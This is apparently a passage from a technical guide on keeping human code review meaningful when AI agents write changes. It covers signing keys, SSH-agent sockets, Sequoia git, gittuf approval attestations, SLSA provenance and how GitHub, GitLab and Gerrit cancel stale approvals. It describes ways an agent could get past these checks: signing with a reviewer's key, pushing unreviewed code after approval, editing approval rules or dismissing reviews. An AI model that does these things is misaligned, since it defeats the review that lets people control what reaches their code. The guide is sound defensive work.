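If an agent can use a reviewer's key, no signature from that key is evidence of what the reviewer did. This is why the eIDAS requirement that signatories keep the means of signing under their sole control matters in practice.

Hiding the key file is not enough to stop other software from signing with the key. Developers often load their keys into a background program, such as an SSH agent (unrelated to AI agents), which signs on request without revealing the key. Any software on the same computer that can reach this program's socket, a local communication channel, can get signatures from it.

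Claude Code's settings show how much configuration this can take. Rules that forbid reading a file apply to the agent's built-in file tools and to shell commands it recognises, but Anthropic notes that they do not apply to arbitrary programs the agent starts. For those, the developer needs the sandbox, which restricts commands at the operating-system level. According to Anthropic's May 2026 documentation, the sandbox was off by default. Once on, it blocks local sockets unless the developer permits them. On macOS, a developer can allow individual sockets. Anthropic's example is an SSH agent's socket, which a reviewer should avoid allowing. On Linux, the developer can only allow all sockets or none.

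A password manager can hold the signing key and ask the developer to confirm its use. 1Password, for example, requests a fingerprint or similar proof before signing a commit. According to its guide, a developer who uses the same key to sign and to push can then push without another prompt, so one confirmation can cover both actions.

A touch-activated hardware key offers stronger protection. The private key stays inside a device that signs only after someone touches it, so software on the computer cannot copy the key or sign commits while the developer is asleep. The touch is good evidence that a person was present, but weak evidence of what they thought they were signing. Most of these devices have no screen and sign the hash they receive from the computer, so someone who expects to sign a merge of T1 could be signing T2. Some models can also accept several requests after a single touch.

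### A signing policy inside the repository

Sequoia git, which Walfield presented in January 2026, adds a policy for signing keys, which Git lacks. Each project keeps an `openpgp-policy.toml` file in its repository that lists the contributors, their public keys and what each may do. Permissions include signing commits, tags and releases, and adding or removing contributors. In Walfield's example, the everyday key may only sign commits, while a separate offline key can add or remove contributors.

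Sequoia git checks each commit against the policy in its parent, so someone can't add themselves to the list and authorize that same commit by signing it with their new key. The verifier first chooses a commit they already trust, called the trust root. The tool then looks for a path from the trust root to the latest commit on which every commit after the trust root satisfies the policy of a parent on that path. This works offline and doesn't require the forge or a central authority.

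In Walfield's demonstration, the policy authorises Alice but not Bob. Bob's commit has a valid signature, but Sequoia git rejects it because his key is not in the policy. Alice can accept the work by re-signing it as her own commit or by making a signed merge commit. The merge keeps Bob's original signature, and the tool accepts the result because a valid path runs through Alice's commits. Work from an AI agent without an entry in the policy would likewise need a signature from an authorised contributor to be accepted.

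The policy can change over time, so that after a contributor leaves, their old commits remain valid but new ones fail. If a contributor revokes a compromised key, the project can list the earlier commits it still considers good. GitHub's permanent label has no such step, so every previously verified commit stays verified.

Projects can run the check on their own Git server, or as an automatic test on a forge such as GitLab or GitHub. Users who download the code can also run it themselves, and would notice if a forge had inserted a commit or handed the project to a new maintainer who is not in the policy. The check for release archives is still incomplete. Walfield also acknowledges that the system can't detect social engineering, in which someone persuades an authorised contributor to accept harmful work.

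With Sequoia git, anyone can check that an authorised key accepted a commit, but the signature doesn't show that anyone reviewed it. A developer needs the same permission to merge someone else's work as to commit their own, and none of the permissions Walfield lists requires a second person to approve what the developer signs.

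## Approval records that name a hash

A commit signature doesn't record a review, so the project has to keep that record somewhere else. Most forges store it in a database. If Alice approves the agent's pull request, the forge saves her decision and looks it up when someone tries to merge it. The database is not part of the Git repository, so a clone contains the merged files but no proof that Alice approved them.

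Outsiders cannot check a forge's record of an approval. Yelgundhalli and colleagues note that forges identify people through login systems, which third parties can't verify the way they can verify a signature. The review rules are just as hard to check, because a forge shows them in full only to people who are allowed to change them. A dishonest forge could report to Bob that Alice had approved a change, and to Alice that Bob had.

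A team that trusts its forge may not mind this. It matters more later, when a build system or a customer has to check whether anyone approved T1 and the forge is the only source. The alternative is a signed approval that identifies the content by its hash and that anyone can copy along with the project.

### The in-toto format

Both systems described below use the attestation format of in-toto, an open framework for signed statements about how software was made. Each attestation has a predicate, which holds the claim. A statement contains the predicate and ties it to an artifact, and an envelope contains the statement and its signatures. A bundle can group several attestations.

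The statement is the part that matters most for approvals. Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, it lists one or more subjects by digest and gives the predicate's type so that software can interpret the claim. The envelope doesn't depend on what the claim is about. It holds the encoded statement, a label for the statement's format and at least one signature, according to the documentation for DevGuard, a software security tool.

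SLSA (2023) gives an example for a project called foo. One attestation records that a build system checked out a particular commit, and another records a human review of the same commit. In outline, the second one looks like this:

```
envelope:     signature(s) over everything below
  statement:  subject         foo, gitCommit abcdef123456
              predicate type  human review
    predicate:  details of the review
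```

A verifier compares the digest in the subject with the commit it has and then checks the signature. If the two attestations named different commits, the review would not count for that build.

The format doesn't specify whose signature counts as an approval, so a project needs a policy that does. It also can't show that someone has withheld an attestation, so the project needs a log as well. gittuf, a system that Yelgundhalli and colleagues presented in 2025, adds both to an ordinary Git repository.

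### What a gittuf approval contains

gittuf stores its data in the repository under separate references, so it works on GitHub, GitLab and other forges without their help. Its approval attestation has three fields. For Alice's approval of the agent's change, where C0 is the commit on main that holds T0, they would be:

```
TargetRef:     refs/heads/main
FromTargetID:  C0    (a commit)
ToTargetID:    T1    (a tree)
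signature:     Alice
```

These names come from gittuf's design document. An early version of the code called the last two fields `fromRevisionID` and `targetTreeID`, which makes it clearer that the first is a commit and the second is a tree.

The branch name stops anyone from using an approval for an experimental branch to change main. SLSA also ties approvals to the repository, but none of the three fields identifies it. The same approval would therefore match a fork whose main branch also points to C0, if the fork's policy trusted Alice's key.

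The starting commit prevents a rewind, in which someone uses an old approval to bring back an old version. Suppose T1 had a bug that the project fixed in T3. An approval that named only main and T1 would still permit a push that replaced T3 with T1. Because the approval also names C0, it stops matching once main moves past C0. For a new branch or tag, the starting-commit field is zero.

The target tree identifies the files that Alice expects on main after the merge. A commit hash wouldn't work because the merge commit doesn't exist yet when Alice approves, and its hash will depend on the time of the merge, among other things. Git's `merge-tree` command can compute the tree before the merge. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of gittuf*, approvals have used this tree since version 0.4.

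Naming both the start and the result makes the approval strict. If a colleague merges something else into main first, Alice's approval fails even when the two changes are unrelated, and she has to sign a new one. This is a small nuisance on a quiet project, but on a very busy branch her approval might be out of date before anyone could use it.

Because the approval names a tree, it doesn't cover the agent's commit messages or the intermediate commits on its branch.

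### Who may approve

A gittuf policy starts with a root of trust, a signed file that lists the repository owners' keys and how many of them must sign any change to it. The root of trust also lists the keys that control the main rule file. Each rule in that file covers certain branches, tags or folders and has its own list of keys and threshold (the minimum number of signatures).

In the paper's example, changes to main need signatures from two of Alice, Bob and Carol. One person signs an approval attestation, and a second makes the update and signs its log entry. An approval can carry several signatures, so a project can set higher thresholds. The verifier ignores an approval signed with the same key as the log entry, so no one is counted twice.

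An AI agent's key doesn't count toward this threshold unless somebody adds it to the rule. If the agent writes a change, Alice approves it and Bob merges it, then two people have agreed to it, as SLSA's two-party clause requires. The agent can still push anything to its own branch, because gittuf lets any key change a branch that no rule covers.

Owners can delegate part of the policy. In the same example, Alice controls the folder for an iPhone app and lets Dana and George change it, but she can't give anyone access to the Android folder. For a folder rule, gittuf checks who signed the commits that changed the folder's files. If an agent changes a protected folder and signs the commits with its own key, they could therefore cause a warning even if the change to main had enough approvals.

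On a typical forge, one administrator can change the review rules alone. In the example policy, two of three root keys must sign a new root of trust, and two of three other keys must sign a new main rule file. An owner can also keep a separate key for policy changes and use an everyday key for code, so an agent that obtains the everyday key can't use it to rewrite the rules.

### The log, and how a verifier refuses T2

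A forge could hide some signed approvals or move main back to an older commit, so gittuf keeps a reference state log of every push to a branch or tag and every change to the policy or stored approvals. Each entry is a signed Git commit that contains the reference, its new target and a sequence number. Like any commit, it also includes its parent's hash, so nobody can remove or reorder old entries unnoticed.

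In the running example, the log might contain:

```
entry 7   refs/gittuf/attestations  ->  now includes Alice's approval
entry 8   refs/heads/main           ->  C1, a commit that holds T1
```

Alice signed entry 7 and Bob signed entry 8. When Carol verifies main, her gittuf client does the following:

1. It finds the policy that was in force just before entry 8, which requires two signatures for main.
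2. It checks that Bob's key is on the list. That gives one signature.
3. It looks up the previous position of main, C0, and the tree of the new commit, T1.
4. It searches the approvals recorded by then for one that names main, C0 and T1. It finds Alice's, checks her signature and has the second one.

Now suppose the agent pushed T2 to its branch after Alice's review and Bob merged the branch without noticing. Entry 8 then points to C2, a commit that holds T2. Carol's client searches for an approval of main from C0 to T2 and finds none. Bob's signature is valid, but the policy requires two, so verification fails even if no one remembers which version Alice read.

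This check happens after the push. A forge without gittuf support accepts C2 and serves it to everyone, and people who use plain Git will download it without a warning. gittuf can keep C2 from spreading further only where someone runs the check, for example in a deployment pipeline that stops when the check fails.

Anyone with a gittuf client and push access can then repair main. The client adds an annotation to the log that revokes the bad entry and any later entries for the same branch, which build on unapproved work. It then adds a new commit with the last valid tree, T0. Moving main back to C0 would be riskier, because Git on a colleague's computer that already had C2 might treat that copy as ahead of the forge and keep the bad version. People have to reapply any good changes made in the meantime.

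### Checking without the forge

Every client has the log, the policy and the approvals, so each one can repeat the check without relying on the forge's result. Yelgundhalli and colleagues emphasise that one honest verifier with push access is enough to detect and correct a violation, even if all the others are compromised.

A dishonest forge could still show different logs to different people. If it drops Alice's latest entry, Bob and Carol may continue without it, but Alice's client will detect that their log is missing her entry. To hide the split, the forge would have to recreate their entries on top of Alice's, which would require their signing keys.

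The forge could also freeze the log for one person by always serving them an old copy. The paper treats this as out of scope because developers talk to each other and would soon notice. That is reasonable for a team of people, but less so for an unattended build server, which could, without anyone noticing, keep building an old version that was properly approved at the time.

The log also preserves each version of the policy. A verifier checks each new policy against the one before it. It checks an old change against the rules and keys that were valid when the change was made, so revoking a key invalidates only signatures made with it afterward. This works only if the software can distinguish the current policy from an old one. Software versions before 0.14.0 had a flaw that let someone with push access to the log restore an outdated policy, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-44544*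 (2026).

In the paper, every gittuf client verifies whenever it exchanges data with the forge. According to the design document, last changed in May 2025, the software did not yet verify new entries automatically when it fetched them. The check may therefore happen less often than the paper describes, and a project that relies on gittuf would do well to make verification a fixed step in its pipeline.

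gittuf doesn't remove the weakness of SHA-1 tree hashes either. The paper leaves weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms out of scope and lists support for other hash functions as future work.

### What verification costs

Yelgundhalli and colleagues tested gittuf on the repositories of Git itself and Kubernetes, a system for running software on clusters of machines. They protected the main branch in both. In Git, they also protected a range of release tags, and in Kubernetes they added 30 rules for separate projects in the same repository, covering almost 12,000 files and more than 2,400 contributors' keys.

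The extra data made the Git repository 3.62% larger, from 273 to 283 MiB, in the compressed form that Git sends over the network. The Kubernetes repository grew by 1.51% in the same form. In uncompressed form, Git grew by 0.70% and Kubernetes by 1.85%.

The time depended mostly on whether gittuf had to check rules for files:

| Pushes verified | Git, branch and tag rules | Kubernetes, branch rule | Kubernetes, branch and file rules |
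|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 s | 0.95 s | 2.86 s |
| 20 | 0.70 s | 1.19 s | 11.77 s |
| 100 | 0.71 s | 2.67 s | 47.15 s |
| 1,000 | 1.49 s | 22.11 s | 412.73 s |

Verification was slowest for 20 pushes to Kubernetes with file rules, averaging just under 0.59 seconds per push. With branch rules alone, the average never exceeded 0.1 seconds. That is quick enough for daily work, although verifying 1,000 pushes to Kubernetes at once takes almost seven minutes. Later versions can store the result of a successful check and continue from there.

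The researchers measured these numbers on one laptop-class processor, using log entries they created for past pushes and merges. Their description of the test doesn't include approval attestations, so storing and checking approvals may add to the numbers, though probably not by much, since an approval is a short signed text.

The evidence for gittuf's security is weaker than the evidence for its speed. The researchers examined seven past attacks on source repositories and concluded from gittuf's design that it would have protected against all of them, but they did not replay the attacks.

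### gittuf in 2026

gittuf is usable but still young. OpenSSF's *From Sandbox to Incubating* (2025) announced in June 2025 that the Open Source Security Foundation had moved gittuf up from its earliest project stage, soon after the first beta release. When the paper appeared, several open-source projects, including gittuf itself, were using it, and Bloomberg was running a pilot.

By September 2026, the project had reached version 0.17.0, according to *gittuf*, a package page from the Linux distribution Debian. Debian's own copies were older, and in November its stable release still had version 0.9.0, which predates both the beta and the fix for the policy flaw. Debian had also scheduled gittuf for removal from its testing release on 7 December because of bugs in packages it depends on. A team that wants gittuf today should probably get it directly from the project, though none of this reflects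 on the design.

### SLSA's records come from the forge

SLSA 1.2 instead has the forge sign records about each revision. Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Celebrates New Members, No-Cost Tooling, and Project Milestones* (2026) reported in March that SLSA had reached "Graduated" status at the same foundation.

From Level 2 upwards, SLSA requires the forge to issue source provenance for each new revision on a protected branch, recording who changed the branch, when, and which controls the forge enforced. The forge must create this record when the branch is updated, since a later reconstruction would be less credible. SLSA doesn't prescribe a format, because GitHub, Gerrit and Subversion work too differently. Provenance can consist of several attestations, such as one about the code review and another about how the forge identified the people involved.

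SLSA adds a standard summary, the source verification summary attestation, so that customers who buy software from many suppliers don't have to learn a different format for each one. The issuer, normally the forge, evaluates the provenance and signs the result. The summary identifies the revision by its commit hash and may add the tree hash. It also includes the repository, the outcome and the SLSA level, and should list the branches that pointed to the revision.

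The recipient decides in advance which issuers to trust and up to which level. In SLSA's example configuration, the verifier trusts one forge only up to Level 2, although the forge claims Level 3. The recipient then compares the summary with the expected repository, branch, revision and level. The branch matters because a genuine summary for an experimental branch could otherwise pass as one for a release. Checking the underlying provenance is optional.

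The summary has real advantages. The recipient needs one trusted key for a forge instead of the keys of every reviewer, and the supplier doesn't have to reveal its internal process. SLSA describes this openly as delegation, in which users who trust the verifier need not see the evidence. For an approval of T1, the three kinds of record compare as follows:

| | gittuf approval | SLSA source provenance | SLSA source summary |
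|---|---|---|---|
| Signer | The reviewer | The forge or a tool working with it | The forge or another trusted verifier |
| Time | Before the merge | When the branch changes | After the evidence exists |
| Content named | Branch, old commit, new tree | New commit | New commit, repository, usually branches |
| Claim | This person approved this change | This process produced the commit | The commit meets this level |

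Someone who takes over the forge can issue false provenance and false summaries for T2, but can't produce Alice's signature without her key. The SLSA standard mentions gittuf as one way to manage identities and enforce rules on branches, so the two are not strictly alternatives.

A summary can also depend on less evidence than its reader might expect. SLSA's *source tool* is a proof of concept for GitHub, still in development. For Level 4, it checks that the repository's settings require a pull request and at least one approval, among other things. This is according to SLSA's June 2025 account of how the tool applies the requirements, written for a release candidate of version 1.2. The result shows that GitHub was configured to require a review, but the reader must trust that GitHub enforced it.

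When an agent opens a pull request from its own account, these settings can allow a merge after one person's approval, although SLSA's clause requires two. A reader who sees Level 4 in the summary has to check the provenance to spot such a merge.

A smaller flaw in the published standard is that its list of levels a summary may contain ends at Level 3, apparently by oversight, although two-party review begins only at Level 4.

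### When an app signs for the reviewer

Few reviewers will want to run a separate command to sign each approval. gittuf lets each project decide how to request approvals, and it offers an app that works with GitHub's normal review page. According to gittuf's *github-app*, when a reviewer clicks "Approve", GitHub notifies the app, which writes an approval attestation to the repository. The app also shows on the pull request whether the approvals so far satisfy the gittuf policy.

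This is far more convenient, but Alice hasn't signed anything herself. The signed record shows that the app received a message from GitHub about her approval, so the verifier has to trust the app, the people who run it and GitHub's login system. A compromised forge that couldn't fake Alice's signature might still be able to send the app a false message.

The app also needs permission to push to the repository, which makes it another powerful account to protect. The foundation hosts a public copy for projects on github.com, and organisations can run their own. Running the app on a separate system keeps its key away from the forge, but the forge is still the only source for what Alice clicked.

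The record is still better than a database row in one respect, because once it is in the log, the forge can't quietly delete or alter it, and later verifiers can check it against the tree that arrived on main. When the stakes justify the extra effort, Alice should sign with her own key, kept where the agent can't access it.

### Where the first keys come from

Every later check depends on the first set of root keys. A new gittuf user either gets them through a separate channel, such as directly from the owners, or accepts the keys in the repository at first contact (trust on first use). The second method protects against later substitutions, because a threshold of the old root keys must sign any new set. But if the forge is already dishonest at that point, it can supply its own keys with a matching policy and log, and every check will pass.

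A build server that starts from an empty disk each time keeps nothing from earlier runs, so it will accept whatever it receives unless someone has stored the correct root keys on it beforehand. SLSA's summaries have the same weakness, since the recipient must first obtain the forge's real public key.

A project that adopts gittuf after development has begun also has to trust that everything before the installation was in order. If some developers keep using plain Git, their pushes create no log entries, so the log fully protects a branch only once everyone who contributes to it has switched to gittuf.

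### A valid record of a careless review

All of these checks would succeed even if Alice had approved T1 without opening any files. Her signature shows that her key was used to approve a specific tree for main, and meeting a threshold of two shows that two keys were used. A higher threshold makes it harder for one person, or someone with one stolen key, to get a change through, but it may also encourage each reviewer to rely on the others.

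This problem is worse when an agent writes changes faster than people can read them, because the record has the same three fields whether the approval took ten seconds or two hours. The signature doesn't show which approvals were fast, but an auditor could compare the times in the log with the size of the change and question the fastest ones.

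## Cancelling an approval when the content changes

When the agent pushes T2, nobody has to withdraw a gittuf approval of T1, because the hashes of T1 and T2 don't match. Most forges attach an approval to a pull request, which keeps the same identifier when its content changes. The forge therefore has to detect the change and cancel the approval.

Comparing hashes can hold up changes that are still fine. With active cancellation, an old approval can stay on the page and look valid if the forge fails to detect a change or an administrator has switched cancellation off.

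A forge that cancels approvals also needs a rule for which changes matter. Few reviewers want to review a change again because someone corrected a spelling mistake in the commit message. GitHub, GitLab and Gerrit each define "unchanged" differently.

### GitHub compares diffs

GitHub cancels stale approvals only if the project turns on a setting for it. GitHub then records the state of the diff when Alice approves, and dismisses her approval if the diff later differs from that state. GitHub's examples of what can cause this are a push to the agent's branch, a click on "Update branch", and the merge of a related pull request into main.

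The setting also covers the merge base, the last commit that the agent's branch and main have in common. The diff starts there, so the same added lines can produce a different program if the merge base moves. The documentation is inconsistent about how strict this part is. According to one sentence, GitHub dismisses approvals if the merge base "introduces new changes", but according to another, it requires a new approval whenever the merge base changes. When GitHub announced the rule in 2023, it expected to preserve approvals in most cases where a new merge base brings no new changes.

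A milder alternative leaves older approvals in place but requires someone other than the last person to push to approve the latest push. Suppose a project requires two approvals, and Alice and Bob both approve T1. After the agent pushes T2, Bob can approve again, and Alice's approval of T1 still counts as the second. GitHub describes this as a compromise for complex pull requests with many reviewers. It warns that dismissing stale reviews is safer for anyone worried about "hijacked" pull requests, where someone adds unapproved content after approval.

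Administrators can allow particular roles, teams or apps to bypass the rules. Dismissing a review by hand is even easier, because anyone with write permission can dismiss a request for changes when the reviewer isn't available. The documentation lists no exception for an agent's account. GitHub's *Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets* describes a newer option that limits dismissal to chosen users, teams and apps. A project that gives its agent write permission has good reason to use this option and keep the agent off the list.

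In 2023, GitHub also stopped combining approvals from separate pull requests whose branches pointed to the same commit and had the same target. An approval now counts only for the pull request where the reviewer gave it. Under the old practice, a change could reach a protected branch even though no single pull request had enough approvals. Comparing hashes alone would not have prevented this, because the content and destination were identical.

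### GitLab compares patch IDs

By default, GitLab removes approvals from a merge request, its term for a pull request, after new changes. According to GitLab's *Merge request approval settings*, the paid Premium and Ultimate tiers have an option to keep them.

When someone pushes to the branch, GitLab compares the patch ID of the new diff with that of the previous one and keeps the approvals if they match. GitLab's *Feedback*, a page that collects users' experiences with this comparison, says it was meant to stop rebases from removing approvals when the diff hadn't really changed. GitLab finished introducing the comparison in version 16.7.

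GitLab uses the patch ID to decide whether an approval remains valid, but describes it only as "a reasonably stable and unique identifier". The settings page doesn't specify whether GitLab keeps Git's default of ignoring whitespace, so it is unclear whether changing only the indentation would cancel an approval.

The comparison also produces false alarms. A diff normally shows three unchanged lines on either side of each edit, and the patch ID covers those lines too. If a colleague has changed one of them on main, a rebase gives the agent's change a new patch ID even though the agent's own lines are the same. GitLab's *Do not reset merge request approvals when doing a rebase* describes how this confused one team, which regularly merged main into its branches but only sometimes lost its approvals. The reply was that GitLab was working as intended.

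As a middle course, GitLab projects can choose to remove only the approvals of Code Owners (the people responsible for particular files) whose files a new commit changes. The other approvers don't have to review again, but this assumes that their judgement of T1 didn't depend on the files that changed in T2.

Several other defaults matter when the author is an AI agent:

- The creator of a merge request can't approve it, but other people who added commits to it can.
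- Users can change the approval rules for an individual merge request. The creator can use this to lift the ban on approving their own work, unless the project or the whole GitLab installation blocks such edits.
- If someone else rebases the branch, Git records that person as the committer. GitLab warns that earlier committers might then be able to approve changes they made themselves, even where the project has barred committers from approving.

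The permission to edit rules is probably the most important of these to switch off, since it lets an author with a suitable account weaken the check on its own work. GitLab can also require reviewers to enter a password or log in again before they approve. It offers this for electronic signatures under the FDA's rules, but the extra step should also make it harder for software to approve through a session a reviewer has left open.

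Active cancellation depends on the order in which the forge processes events. GitLab's *Merge request approvals API* describes scripts that create a merge request and immediately approve it. GitLab may still be processing the commits, and when it finishes, it treats them as new and removes the approval. To avoid this, the script can wait before approving, or it can send the commit's hash with the approval to identify the version it covers. According to the documentation, a later push then "doesn't reset the approval". This presumably refers to the delayed processing and not to new content, but the wording is ambiguous.

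### Gerrit copies votes forward

In Gerrit, reviewers vote on numbered versions of a change, called patch sets. A +2 on the Code-Review label means approval, and a −2 is a veto. Each upload creates a new patch set, and Gerrit copies an earlier vote to it only if the vote meets a condition the project has defined. Gerrit's *Review Labels* calls votes that aren't copied "outdated". Gerrit notifies the uploader about them and flags the change for the reviewers who need to vote again.

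The condition can refer to the kind of change between two patch sets. Gerrit defines the main kinds as follows:

| Kind | Files before the change | Diff, including the lines around each edit | Commit message |
|---|---|---|---|
| `NO_CHANGE` | Same | Same | Same |
| `NO_CODE_CHANGE` | Same | Same | May differ |
| `TRIVIAL_REBASE` | May differ | Same | Same |
| `TRIVIAL_REBASE_WITH_MESSAGE_UPDATE` | May differ | Same | May differ |
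| `REWORK` | May differ | May differ | May differ |

By default, Code-Review votes carry over after a trivial rebase. The optional Verified label, which test systems use to report results, carries over only if the code and the files it builds on are unchanged. A new commit message therefore cancels Alice's vote but not the test result, and a trivial rebase does the opposite. This makes sense because Alice read the message, while the tests ran on the whole tree.

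Kempin's *Support copying of approvals on trivial rebase* describes how Gerrit originally recognised a trivial rebase. Gerrit applied the old change to the new parent commit in a trial merge and compared the resulting tree with the one the author had uploaded. The two had to match exactly, and any extra edit, even to indentation, would give the uploaded tree a different hash.

An exact match shows that the author added nothing, but the code may still not work in its new position. Kempin warned that this feature might let a bad rebase through, for instance if the author swaps two commits and a method is then used before it is declared. Copying approvals on a trivial rebase was off by default at first but is now the default for Code-Review.

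Project owners can loosen the condition. The option `has:unchanged-files` keeps votes as long as the list of changed files is the same, even if their contents change. If T1 and T2 edit the same file, Alice's vote for T1 would carry over to T2. The option `uploaderin` can keep votes whenever a member of a chosen group uploads the new version, so it is a poor fit if the group includes the agent's account. Gerrit advises identifying groups by their permanent ID, because a different group could later take an old name and inherit its exemption. A project can replace rules it inherits from a parent project unless the parent forbids this.

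In Gerrit, vetoes last longer than approvals. A −2 applies to all patch sets until the reviewer changes it, so the agent can't remove an objection by uploading another version. Gerrit also has a lock that blocks new patch sets, meant for use during resource-intensive tests. While the lock is on, the content can't change, so no approval needs to be cancelled.

### Four events, three forges

The table below starts from Alice's approval of T1. "By implication" marks an outcome that follows from the published rule but that the documentation doesn't state.

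| Event | GitHub, dismissal on | GitHub, latest-push rule only | GitLab, default | Gerrit, default Code-Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pushes T2, with new code | Dismisses the approval | Keeps it, but someone other than the pusher must approve T2 | Removes it | Doesn't copy it |
| The agent rebases without a conflict | Unclear, because GitHub's descriptions differ | Unclear, for the same reason | Keeps it, unless lines near an edit have changed | Copies it; unclear if lines near an edit have changed |
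| The agent edits only the commit message | Keeps it, by implication | Unclear whether this counts as a push that needs review | Keeps it, by implication | Doesn't copy it |
| Someone else's change reaches main first, and the agent's branch stays as it is | Keeps it, unless the diff or merge base changes | Keeps it, unless the merge base changes | Unclear, because the rule covers only pushes to the agent's branch | Keeps it, because there is no new patch set |

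All three forges can stop the plain case of T2, although GitHub needs a setting for it. They differ most in how they treat commit messages. Gerrit's strictness about them makes sense when an AI agent writes the message, because a reviewer may have relied on it to understand the change.

Gerrit's entry for rebases is partly unclear because its documentation gives two tests that can produce different results. The diff must be the same, including the surrounding lines, which the documentation describes as the case when Git had no conflict to resolve. But Git can sometimes rebase a change without a conflict even though a line near the edit is different.

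For GitLab, the last row may also depend on how the branches relate. GitLab's *Add support to keep approvals in a stacked Merge Request* asks for a way to keep approvals when one merge request builds on another and the earlier one is merged first, which suggests that GitLab removes them in at least some of these cases.

A gittuf approval would fail in the last row because it records the commit that main started from. The forges mostly keep the approval, so the merge can produce a tree that Alice never saw.

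### When the merge creates something new

Suppose a colleague renames a function, and the agent's change adds a call to the old name. If the edits are in different places, Git can merge them without reporting a conflict. The combined program is then broken, even though both reviewers approved working code.

GitHub checks that a merge contains what its own software would have produced, though it doesn't require anyone to approve the combined tree. Before the changes of 2023, a user could create the merge commit on their own computer, and GitHub would accept it if it had the right parent commits, even if it included unreviewed changes. Now the files must exactly match GitHub's own merge, but only on branches that use stale-review dismissal or the latest-push rule.

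The rule also affects people who resolve merge conflicts by hand. If GitHub can't produce a merge, there is no GitHub-generated version for a manual merge to match. The author presumably has to resolve the conflict on the pull request's branch, where the resolution becomes part of the diff and reviewers can see it.

Tests can catch some of the errors that come from combining changes. When a project requires tests to pass before a merge, GitHub's default "strict" mode also requires the branch to include the latest version of main. "Loose" mode drops that condition, at the risk that incompatible changes are first combined on main. Using strict mode with dismissal can lead to repeated reviews, because each merge into main makes every other open pull request out of date, and GitHub lists updating a branch as an example of an action that can cancel a pull request's approvals.

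A merge queue avoids most of this work. GitHub's *Managing a merge queue* describes the process, which for two pull requests runs like this:

1. The first pull request meets the branch's requirements, including any required reviews, and someone with write access adds it to the queue.
2. GitHub creates a temporary branch with the latest main and the first change, and the required tests run on it.
3. Someone adds the second pull request. GitHub creates another temporary branch with main and both changes, and tests that too.
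4. If both sets of tests pass, GitHub merges the branch that contains both changes.
5. If the first set fails, GitHub removes the first pull request and rebuilds the other branch without it.

The temporary branches have different commit hashes from the pull requests. The documentation mentions no new human approval, so only the tests examine the combined changes. GitHub can merge up to 100 pull requests at once this way. One setting lets a pull request with failed tests merge if the last one in its group passes. This is meant for tests that fail at random, but it makes the tests a weaker substitute for a reviewer.

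According to GitHub's *Merging a pull request with a merge queue*, an administrator can also bypass the queue and merge directly, without waiting for the requirements to be met, if the branch's settings allow it.

A queue also makes everyone depend on the forge's own merge software. GitHub (2026) reported that on 23 April 2026, a fault in its queue produced incorrect merges that undid earlier changes, affecting 2,092 pull requests in 658 repositories. The incident lasted about four and a half hours, according to GitHub's *Incident with Pull Requests* (2026), and The Stack reported that GitHub learned of the problem from its customers. Git still had all the commits, but GitHub couldn't safely repair every repository automatically.

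Cancelling stale approvals wouldn't have helped, because the content of the pull requests hadn't changed. Comparing the result with GitHub's own merge wouldn't have helped either, because that merge was wrong. SLSA requires an attestation for merge trains that the result equals the approved changes in sequence, which is aimed at this kind of error. It would work only if the software that checks the result doesn't have the same fault.

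### What repeated review costs

The main argument against cancelling approvals is that reviewers' time is scarce. For this reason, SLSA left cancellation out of its requirements for several editions.

SLSA's *Threats and mitigations*, an early edition of its threat analysis, gave the reason that code review was already too burdensome for most projects and that adding to the burden would not serve SLSA's goals. The authors wanted to reconsider once better tools had reduced the burden. SLSA's *Source integrity threats*, in a draft for version 1.0, left open whether better tooling or a separate level might solve the problem. A draft of version 1.1 still had the original reasoning.

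The final version 1.1 of SLSA let producers accept the risk, dismiss reviews after new changes, or keep the old reviews and require someone to review at least the last revision. Dismissal adds "substantial friction", according to SLSA. Version 1.2 removed the option of accepting the risk and assigned the threat to Source Level 4.

The change is smaller than version 1.2's description of the safeguard suggests. The description is of cancelling approvals whenever the proposal changes, but the recommended solution is to require review of the most recent revision. Under that reading, a project might be able to keep some older approvals, much as it can under GitHub's latest-push rule. The strictest form of the safeguard, "Reset votes on all changes", is only an optional control in SLSA. It revokes every earlier approval and requires all the reviewers to approve again, although they can be the same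 people as before. It is meant for repositories with the highest security needs.

None of these editions measures the lost productivity, but GitLab has published figures for a single merge request in its own project. GitLab's *Draft*, a proposal to make approval resets less frequent, reports that the request had all five of its approvals by 5 March 2026. A rebase the next day removed them all, and GitLab didn't merge the request until 9 March. The delay blocked four other merge requests that depended on this one, and GitLab wasted about 10.5 hours of computing time on tests.

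This is one case, chosen to support a change in the software, and the four days included a weekend. It also shows the burden of a false alarm more than that of cancellation itself, because the code counts as identical before and after the rebase in the proposal. A more precise comparison would have spared the five reviewers without letting a changed version through.

GitLab has been looking for one for years. GitLab's *Smarter approval resets in merge requests*, a plan open since 2018, complains that authors have to collect approvals again even when nothing functional has changed. The draft proposes two remedies:

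- GitLab would calculate the patch ID without the surrounding lines, so that edits near the agent's change no longer affect it.
- GitLab would recognise a push as a pure rebase if it rewrites the branch's history, has the same number of commits with matching authors, dates and messages, and contains an equivalent diff. If this check failed with an error, GitLab would remove the approvals as before.

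The draft calls the comparison of diffs critical because an author can forge the other details. Its claim that a patch ID without surrounding lines still reflects all code changes seems too optimistic. Patch IDs already ignore line numbers, so they need the surrounding lines to tie an edit to its place in the file, and the same line of code can do different things in different places. Gerrit's trial merge avoids this problem because it compares complete trees.

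AI agents both strengthen and weaken the argument that repeated reviews take too much time. An agent can respond to every comment with a new revision within minutes, and each revision may require another review. GitHub reports that development by agents has accelerated sharply since late December 2025, and that merged pull requests peaked at 90 million, apparently in one month. In April 2026, it was planning for 30 times the capacity it had then. Nobody expects the number of human reviewers to grow that much, and people who have to approve the same change for the fifth time may stop reading it, as they do with an agent's repeated requests for permission.

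But SLSA's early judgement was about projects where a colleague would have to slip in a change after the review, which most colleagues never do. An agent that keeps working after the approval routinely changes the content. If the old approval stays valid, unreviewed code reaches main without anyone intending it. It may be easier to ask for human approval later, when the agent has finished and its tests have passed, because fewer later revisions would then cancel the approval.

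## From approved source to the software that runs

Alice has approved T1 and Bob has merged it, so main holds exactly the files that Alice read. But users usually install a program that a build system compiles from those files, and Alice never saw that program. Her approval would look the same whether the build system compiled T1 faithfully or added something to it.

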